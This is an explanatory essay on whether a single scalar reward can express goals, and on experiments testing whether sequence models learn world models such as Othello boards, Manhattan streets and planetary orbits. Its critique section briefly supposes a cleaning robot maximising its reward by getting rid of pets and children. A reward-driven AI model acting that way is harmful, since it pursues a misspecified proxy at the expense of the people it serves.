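Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* traces the best-known version of that hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In 2004 he proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number, called the reward, that an agent receives over time. If this is true, a designer could express any goal, from winning at chess to running a hospital, by deciding how much reward each event earns.

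Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind later made a different claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They argue that an agent that maximises one reward in a rich environment would develop most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. They warn against confusing this claim about what an agent learns while pursuing a reward with the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a number can express what the agent should do.

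### Abilities from a single reward

Silver and colleagues imagine a squirrel whose only reward is having enough to eat. To keep its hunger low, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places and remember them. It may also have to bluff about where the nuts are so that others don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would similarly have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, predict messes from what people say, and persuade children to make fewer of them.

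"Reward is enough" argues that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected could collect more by understanding tides, building tools, or starting a company. This resembles the argument that complexity comes from the training data, except that here it comes from the environment instead of text.

The strongest example in "Reward Is Enough" is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero learned all of them from the one reward and found new opening sequences. It also learned to play safely when ahead, which makes sense because a narrow win earned as much as a large one.

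AlphaZero's only reward was the result at the end of each game, but its network learned to estimate the likely winner from any position, which gave the program feedback on individual moves. The network also learned, using a cross-entropy loss, to predict the moves that a search through possible continuations favoured. The reward defined the goal, and these predictions helped the program reach it.

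Go suits this method unusually well because the rules define winning exactly, nothing else matters, and a program can play millions of games without harming anyone. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Go is a simple environment, and they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn in a richer one. They call the step to general intelligence a conjecture.

They also argue that prediction alone can't be enough, because it provides no principle for choosing actions. Imitating people does provide one, but it may limit an agent to what people already do. Records of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

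Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. A person could add rules against this to the reward, but would have to think of them and revise them whenever the family gets a new pet or has a baby. Silver and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the cleanliness by occasional inspection, but Glukhov doubts that a robot could safely learn by trial and error what it must never do.

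This objection does not refute the claim about abilities, because a robot that could get rid of a whole family would need to be at least as capable as one that asked the children to wipe their feet. The example shows that a reward can be good enough to produce abilities and still be a very poor description of what anyone wants.

### Two goals and three policies

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that one reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they dispute the assumption that the reward should be a scalar, or single number. A self-driving car, for example, has to save time and energy and avoid harming people, and they would give it a separate reward for each goal. Silver and colleagues had answered that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting can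 rule out reasonable compromises.

Suppose a robot delivers medicine to two hospital wards and can follow one of three policies, or rules for choosing actions. It can spend all day on the first ward and meet all of that ward's needs, do the same for the second, or divide the day between them. If it divides the day, it loses a tenth of its time travelling and meets only 45 per cent of each ward's needs.

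| Policy | Ward 1 | Ward 2 | Average of the two | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only ward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Serve only ward 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divide the day | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Let the weights on wards 1 and 2 be w and 1 − w, with neither negative. The three policies score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so dividing the day never wins, and the weights only determine which ward gets everything. Scoring each policy by the lower of its two ward scores also gives a single number, but selects the divided day. So the problem in this example comes from adding up the goals, and combining them into one number in a different way avoids it.

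The robot could also toss a coin each morning and serve whichever ward wins. Over many days, each ward would have half of its needs met on average, which is better than 45 per cent for both. This is acceptable if the wards keep enough stock to get through a bad run of tosses, but not if patients need their medicine every day, because each toss leaves one ward with nothing. It also doesn't help much with a decision that people make only once.

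The coin therefore beats the divided day, 0.5 to 0.45, only if one averages over many days before taking the minimum. If one takes the minimum each day and then averages, the coin scores 0 and the divided day still scores 0.45.

A weighted sum can't make the coin's fair treatment score higher than neglecting one ward either. With equal weights, the coin and always serving ward 1 both score 0.5. With a weight of 0.51 on ward 1, always serving ward 1 is strictly best.

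Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state of the environment and the agent's action in it, because they make planning and learning easier. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider designers who have several Markov rewards and some rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the totals. For example, no single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by their lowest total, unless the same reward always has the lowest total.

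The theorem doesn't apply to the daily minimum, but only because the minimum isn't a Markov reward of the usual kind. Calculating the evening's score requires knowing what the robot delivered throughout the day.

The designer can make the divided day optimal by giving the robot a point whenever it does what that policy would do. Skalse and Abate note that this works for any fixed policy without randomness, so if a task is just a policy to follow, one reward can always express it. But the designer then has to know the right policy in advance. Skalse and Abate prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to distinguish between better and worse policies that fall short of it.

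### When preferences reduce to one reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tries to establish exactly which goals a reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. Since the results of actions are uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. A single Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

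| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or both are equally good | Refusing to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both A and B doesn't change which is better | Keeping the average number of accidents below a limit |
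| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Avoiding accidents at any price |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An event that comes first scales the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor | Caring less about further gains as the total grows |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four conditions in their work on game theory. Preferences that meet them can be represented by a utility, a number u for each history whose expected value is higher for better gambles. That is already enough for a reward of some kind, because the designer can pay the agent the increase in utility after each event:

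reward = u(history including the new event) − u(history before it)

This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes that dependence. If event t comes before history h, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the event itself, and γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, discounts whatever comes later. The same event now always earns the same reward, apart from the discount. Bowling and colleagues provide a version of the theorem for the proof-checking program Lean.

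The theorem doesn't settle Sutton's hypothesis, because it leaves open whether people's goals should meet the conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that Completeness always makes sense. They ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A person can choose between the two without believing that such a scale exists, but anyone who writes down a reward has to set their relative values.

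### Risk, constraints and strict priorities

Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises the expected total would take it. Taking the square root of the total before averaging expresses the cautious preference, because the guaranteed reward is then worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66.

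This value is a single number, and it meets the first four conditions. But the first 5 points add 2.24 to it and the next 5 add only 0.93, so the reward for an event depends on what the agent has already earned, which breaks the fifth condition. If the state includes the running total, a Markov reward works again. So Silver and colleagues were right that one reward can express an aversion to risk, provided the state contains enough information.

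Some forms of caution are harder to accommodate. Suppose a designer scores each option by its average total minus three times the variance of that total. A guaranteed total of 1 then scores higher than a guaranteed total of 0. Now suppose each option has an even chance of being replaced by 0. The first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. The second is still a guaranteed 0, so it scores 0. The designer now prefers the second option, which breaks Independence and means turning down a chance to gain 1 with no risk of loss.

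Bowling and colleagues show that constraints also violate Independence. For example, a courier might want to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than 0.1 accidents a day.

| Option | Deliveries a day | Accidents a day | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast route | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| Safe route half of the time, otherwise stay at home | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
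| Fast route half of the time, otherwise stay at home | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The safe route is better than the fast one, which exceeds the limit. But if the courier stays at home on a random half of the days, the fast route is within the limit and allows more deliveries, so adding the same third option to both routes reverses the preference.

The best plan is to take each route half of the time, which gives 7.5 deliveries and 0.1 accidents. As with the coin toss between the hospital wards, no single reward makes this plan better than all the others. If an accident subtracts as much reward as 25 deliveries add, the two routes and every mixture of them are equally good. If it subtracts more, always taking the safe route is best, and if it subtracts less, always taking the fast route is best.

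A legal limit on average emissions works exactly like the courier's constraint, and a company that has to obey the limit can't choose a penalty per unit of emissions instead. The constraint can be questioned when there is a choice, because it is odd that a dangerous route becomes acceptable when the courier stays at home on other days. Someone who dislikes accidents for their own sake might do better to set a penalty for each one.

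Strict priorities violate Continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a condition they call "Safety First", under which any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. No penalty can express this. If a disaster costs a million points, an agent will accept any risk below one in a million to gain one point, and a larger penalty only lowers that threshold.

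Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences meet the first three conditions but not Continuity, lists of numbers can represent them, ordered like words in a dictionary. One compares the first numbers, and looks at the second only if the first are equal. For Safety First, two numbers are enough. The agent first maximises its chance of avoiding the disaster, then uses the ordinary reward to choose between equally safe options.

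They extend the theorem to sequences of events, on the assumption that past events don't change preferences about the future. The utility then follows nearly the same formula as before:

u(e followed by h) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(h)

The reward r(e) for event e is now a list of numbers, and the discount Γ(e) is a matrix, or table of numbers. The matrix can let the higher priority affect the lower one, but not the reverse. Shakerinava and colleagues also show that the best policies under strict priorities, unlike those under constraints, keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary best policies.

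Few people follow strict priorities, even though they sound attractive for safety. Almost every action slightly changes the risk of a disaster, so if safety came strictly first, the second goal would hardly ever affect the choice. A courier with these priorities would never leave home to make a delivery. A large but finite penalty for disasters is usually closer to what people want, although someone then has to decide how large it should be.

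### More rewards or a richer state

The fifth condition can fail even for a very simple goal. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, and in each room it can press a button or leave it alone. The designer wants it to press the button in exactly one of the rooms and doesn't care which. With a Markov reward, the value of a policy is a part that depends on its action in the first room plus a part that depends on its action in the second. Therefore

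value(press in first only) + value(press in second only) = value(press in both) + value(press in neither)

No Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the left-hand side would then be larger than the right.

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the same problem with two rewards and a minimum total for each. One reward gives a point for each press and the other takes a point away. Points count for 10 per cent less with each step into the future. Pressing in both rooms then gives a total of 10 for the first reward, pressing in neither gives 0, and pressing in one gives 4.7 or 5.3, depending on the room. Miura requires at least 2 for the first reward and at least −8 for the second. Only the acceptable policies meet both requirements. The second reward is the negative of the first, so it adds no information,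 but its minimum keeps the first reward's total from going above 8, which a minimum on the first reward alone can't do.

Miura also gives a geometric test that represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. One reward with a threshold can separate good policies from bad ones exactly when the region spanned by the good points doesn't overlap the region spanned by the bad ones. Several rewards can separate them as long as no bad point lies within the good region. For policies without randomness, some number of rewards is always enough, unless a good policy and a bad one lead to the same behaviour.

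The two-room problem can also be solved with one reward if the state records the agent's previous action. The designer can then give a point whenever the latest action differs from the previous one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which studied goals of this kind, attributes all the failures it found to allowing only Markov rewards.

An earlier version of Skalse and Abate's paper had the title *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. That title overstates the case for goals that break only the fifth condition, because a reward can express them if the state has more memory. It is more accurate for constraints on averages, strict priorities and values that nobody can compare. Each of these breaks one of the other four conditions, so no utility can represent it, however much memory the state has.

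Skalse and Abate add another kind of goal, which they call modal. These goals concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, as in the instruction "always be able to return to the start." If a robot never goes back, its history alone may not show whether it obeyed.

More expressive ways of stating goals can be harder to optimise. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating goals, including Markov rewards, several rewards at once, and formulas of logic that describe acceptable sequences of events. It found none that could express nearly everything and was also easy to optimise with current methods. A designer may therefore reasonably choose a single reward that is slightly wrong over a perfect description that current methods can't optimise well.

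Even when one reward does express a goal, its total isn't an absolute measure of success. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only as part of a way of ranking behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. The value of the cross-entropy loss is easier to interpret because it measures bits per token.

Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping several rewards separate. If people's priorities change, an agent that has learned about each goal separately can adapt without starting again. If something goes wrong, the agent's designers can see which trade-off it made. Designers can have both advantages and still combine the rewards into one number for training, so these are reasons to record the goals separately even where one reward would be enough.

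### Natural selection as a precedent

Vladymyrov compares training to natural selection, where the simple objective is to adapt or perish, which doesn't specify wings or lungs. Vladymyrov suggests that a single metric could sum up the success of evolution on the whole planet by measuring how well organisms have adapted to their environments, though the metric need not have risen steadily. Silver and colleagues likewise describe reproductive success as one possible reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence.

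Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises for reproduction, but point out that the resulting animals pursue many other things. An animal eats because it is hungry and drinks because it is thirsty, and it need not know that this helps it to reproduce. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude that no single reward could combine pain and hunger.

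That conclusion is premature. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) note that one reward can combine several drives, and that their weights can depend on the state, so that food earns more reward when the animal is hungry. They think the real difficulty is that bodily drives have lethal limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within a range, not maximise it. If it has to gather food while keeping its average risk below some level, it faces the same problem as the courier, and its best policy may be to choose at random, with even odds, whether to forage.

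Their more radical objection is that replication has "no scalar optimum". Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and there is no fact about which is better, so Hamidi and Deacon say that evolution violates Completeness. They describe evolution as having two engines, one that improves organisms within a way of life and one that produces new ways of life. Organisms escape competition by finding new niches, which changes the environment for others. A species doesn't need to be the best at anything, as long as enough of its members survive to reproduce. They add that random drift and periods of weak selection also seem necessary to explain why life became more complex.

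This is a good objection to Vladymyrov's planetary metric but a weaker one to the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals of agents and their designers. Evolution has no designer who needs to choose between grass and grasshoppers. A requirement to survive also doesn't violate Completeness by itself, because one can rank all survivors equally and above everything that died out.

The objection does point to real differences between selection and training on a loss. One can compare any two models by their loss on a fixed body of text, and the entropy sets a lower limit on the expected loss. The text doesn't change when a model gets better at predicting it, whereas a faster predator changes what its prey needs to survive. AlphaZero is closer to evolution in this respect, because it played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Selection also depends on useful mutations appearing,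 while the gradient gives a direction for every parameter at once.

The analogy shows that a criterion can lead to complex abilities that are not part of it. This answers the objection that a simple training loss could never do so. But the analogy isn't evidence that lowering the cross-entropy loss will produce any particular ability, since natural selection produced human beings but has also left most bacteria as single cells for billions of years.

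The analogy with evolution is also a poor reason to trust a model's goals. As Vladymyrov mentions, some people choose not to have children, although selection for reproduction shaped their brains. Someone who knew only what selection favored would have guessed wrongly about what these people wanted. Similarly, developers can't infer what a model will pursue when they let it act just from knowing that training lowered its prediction loss.

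## Experiments on whether models learn the process behind their data

It is hard to check whether a language model has learned the process behind ordinary text, because nobody can fully describe that process. Some researchers therefore train models on board games, taxi routes or simulated planets. They know the rules that produced these data, so they can test whether a model with a low loss has learned them.

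### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for the square where a player placed a disc. The model received no information about the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. If a position has ten equally likely legal moves, the lowest possible expected loss is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and any probability the model gives to an illegal move raises the loss above that.

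In held-out games, the model's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

To find out how the model did this, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. Here, the property was whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7 per cent when applied to the trained model, compared with about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network.

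A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe gave a different state for one square. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the board, because its training games contained no such positions.

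Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. A linear probe classified 75 per cent of squares correctly when trained to distinguish black discs from white, but 99.6 per cent when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. This encoding suits the task because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the model's representation, and left an average of 0.10 errors. The original linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect colour rather than ownership, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has not learned something.

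Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's board representation doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest a simpler method may work late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the board representation still changed the model's predicted moves in these positions, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

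Later work reproduced the main result in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a network with four layers and one attention head represented the board about as well as one with eight layers and eight heads. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

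### Taxi routes

A model can pick legal moves at a high rate without having learned the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh would pick a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

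They therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. In the compression test, two different sequences lead to the same state, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, so the model should accept some continuations after one but not the other. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated three sets of routes, written as lists of compass directions. One set contained the shortest routes, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third random walks. The models had 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters, and their most probable next turn was legal almost 100 per cent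 of the time. On new trips, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

The table's last column gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced each turn, with 10 per cent probability, with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
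|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The model trained on random walks clearly did best. But it also had about 40 times as much training text as the first model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of the routes and how much from their number.

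The researchers could not reconstruct an accurate map even from the random-walk model's routes. The reconstructed map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. The researchers then added random mistakes to routes from the true map, at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model had no coherent map.

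Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there at least nine times out of ten. A separate probe identified where a street led in 89.2 per cent of tests at intersections it had not been trained on.

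The researchers also changed the model's representation of the taxi's location. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the representation of its current intersection and added that of another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn from the new location more than half of the time. As with Othello, this shows that the model uses the representation.

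Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the way the model stores its map. The representations of more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Training trips typically began nine turns from their destination, but the trips used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 turns away. Late in a long trip, the signal for the taxi's location can weaken until the signal for another intersection is stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true location.

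To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location throughout each trip. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success in a severe detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The explanation therefore accounts for part of the failure, though more than a quarter of the detoured trips still failed. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The activations gave the correct shared location for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

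The original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on the two kinds of shortest route, which had learned the direction of the destination but little of the map. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections as accurately in those models, and the models almost never completed a trip in the severe detour test.

### Planetary orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions but didn't explain the motion. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity behind them.

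They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to give the force on a planet, which according to Newton is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that already represented these quantities should need few examples to learn to predict the forces. When given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

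In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

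Part of this test was unusually hard because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, which cancels out of the equation for its motion. This difficulty may explain some of the errors, but not why the formulas got the effect of distance wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices made in setting up the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the model's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more similar than those of distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's representation explained only 86 per cent of the variation. A model needs accurate positions to calculate distances, and it needs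 those distances to calculate forces.

Using fewer intervals improved the spatial map, as did giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers. But with ordinary numbers, small errors built up when the model continued its own predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues largely prevented this by adding random noise to the positions the model received in training.

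The remaining choice was how many earlier positions the model could see. Newton's law requires only two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. With more positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both methods:

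| Positions the model could see | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's measurements explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The model that saw 100 positions predicted future motion more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. That choice is fine for predicting these orbits, since both descriptions are correct for one planet and one sun. Newton's is more useful for cases outside the training data, such as a planet moving between two suns.

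The simulation was simpler than the one it was meant to explain, because the sun's gravitational pull was the same for every orbit and there was only one time interval. The probes show only that forces can be read from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a model could use them in a new task. Still, the experiment shows that small changes to the input can determine which of two good descriptions a network learns.

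### The path-star task

In the orbit experiments, training reached a very low error without finding the law the researchers had in mind. Training can also get stuck well above the lowest possible loss on a task that looks easy. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a puzzle called the path-star task.

The puzzle is a graph with several arms leading out from a central node. A model receives the connections in random order, along with the names of the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal and then reverse the path, since every node has only one connection leading towards the centre.

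During training, however, the model always receives the correct path so far, a method called teacher forcing. Once the first node of the correct arm is in the input, the model can find each later node by looking up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer.

The cheat fails only at the first step out of the centre. Suppose there are five arms, each with five nodes including the centre. A model that uses the cheat has to guess among five nodes at that step, for a loss of 2.32 bits, but can predict everything else perfectly, so its average loss is 0.46 bits per token. With 15 nodes in each arm, the average would be only 0.15 bits. In use, the model picks the wrong arm four times out of five and then follows it to the end without error.

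A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, so the mistake does raise the loss. But only one token in each path still rewards the model for working backwards, and a partly learned method doesn't help to predict that token. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as too weak a gradient for the crucial early decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two versions of GPT-2 and a different type of network called Mamba. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that none of them did better than chance, even with two arms of five nodes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) adds that the failure persists with plenty of data, and that a Transformer can learn the solution under a different objective.

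In the path-star task, the model never learns to choose the right arm. This failure differs from the familiar complaint that a language model's errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error on each token has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan, and another program could check its work and correct it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy was to hide the correct path during training and make the model predict all of it at once, which worked for some graphs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that hiding or replacing only some of the earlier nodes was enough. For example, if the first two nodes after the centre are hidden, the model can predict the third by working backwards from the goal, which takes fewer steps than working back to the first. Learning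 to predict the later nodes then helps it learn to predict the first.

Frydenlund kept the ordinary next-token loss in these experiments. Some models exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on small graphs, but success became rarer as the graphs grew. The results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this kind of planning, as Frydenlund argues, but they don't show that ordinary training will find such plans in larger problems.

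Other repairs add a second objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained a model to rank tokens by how soon they would appear. On graphs with five arms of length five, it was the only model with perfect accuracy, while models that predicted several future tokens separately failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state. This model solved nearly 100 per cent of the puzzles for every shape of graph tested. When Beckmann and colleagues used this objective to train a network on random taxi routes, they could read 95 per cent of the streets from it, compared with 82 per cent from a network of the same size trained without the objective.

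The path-star task therefore shows that two objectives with the same ideal solution can differ greatly in whether training finds it.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that behave identically on every input, unlike the models in the experiments described so far. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The researchers can also display each neuron's output as a picture.

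Researchers compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The evolved network had a much more orderly internal structure. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved networks were far better than the trained ones at producing meaningful variations of their pictures.

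Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network implements one idea separately in several places, such as by drawing each half of a symmetrical face independently instead of using the same neurons for both. It is entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other, so that changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues fear that similar structures in large models make it harder for those models to learn new things or to apply a principle in an unfamiliar area.

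The two skull networks produce the same outputs, so they have the same loss on any data, like the two models in the earlier example that compute the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning. However, they also came about differently. The evolved network grew from simpler ones, and visitors chose its ancestors for their looks without aiming at a skull. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences produced the orderly structure. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must always produce disorder, and they present the pictures only as an analogy for language models. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues more generally that minimising average error systematically produces disorderly representations, but offers no experiments.

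### Do networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that large models trained on more and more data will come to represent the world in nearly the same way, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. In support of it, researchers have found that a language model's representation of a caption resembles a vision model's representation of the picture it describes. Yuan and Søgaard's finding that seven language models learned similar features of the Othello board also fits the hypothesis.

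Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, describe the similarity observed so far as rather weak, but prove that it can be perfect in a simplified model. Let h_A(x) be the list of numbers by which a layer of network A represents input x, and h_B(x) the same for network B. They call the layers perfectly aligned if, for some constant c and every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

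c · h_A(x₁) · h_A(x₂) = h_B(x₁) · h_B(x₂)

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and the inner product of two lists measures how similar the two representations are. Aligned networks therefore have similar representations for the same pairs of inputs, though one network's representations may be a rotated or rescaled version of the other's.

The proof applies to deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Most such networks with the lowest possible loss are not aligned. Multiplying a layer's output by almost any invertible matrix and undoing this in the next layer changes the representation but not the network's output. The loss alone therefore can't explain why the networks' representations would converge.

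Ziyin and Chuang find the explanation in the randomness of training. Gradient descent on small batches behaves approximately as if it minimised

average loss + η · average squared size of the gradient

where η is the step size. The earlier model that multiplies its input by u and then by v shows what the second term does. If the training answers contain noise, its average squared gradient is proportional to u² + v², so the second term favours the balanced solution, with u and v both 1, although the loss is the same. In a deep linear network, a similar balance between layers makes all the representations align, even in networks with different depths and widths.

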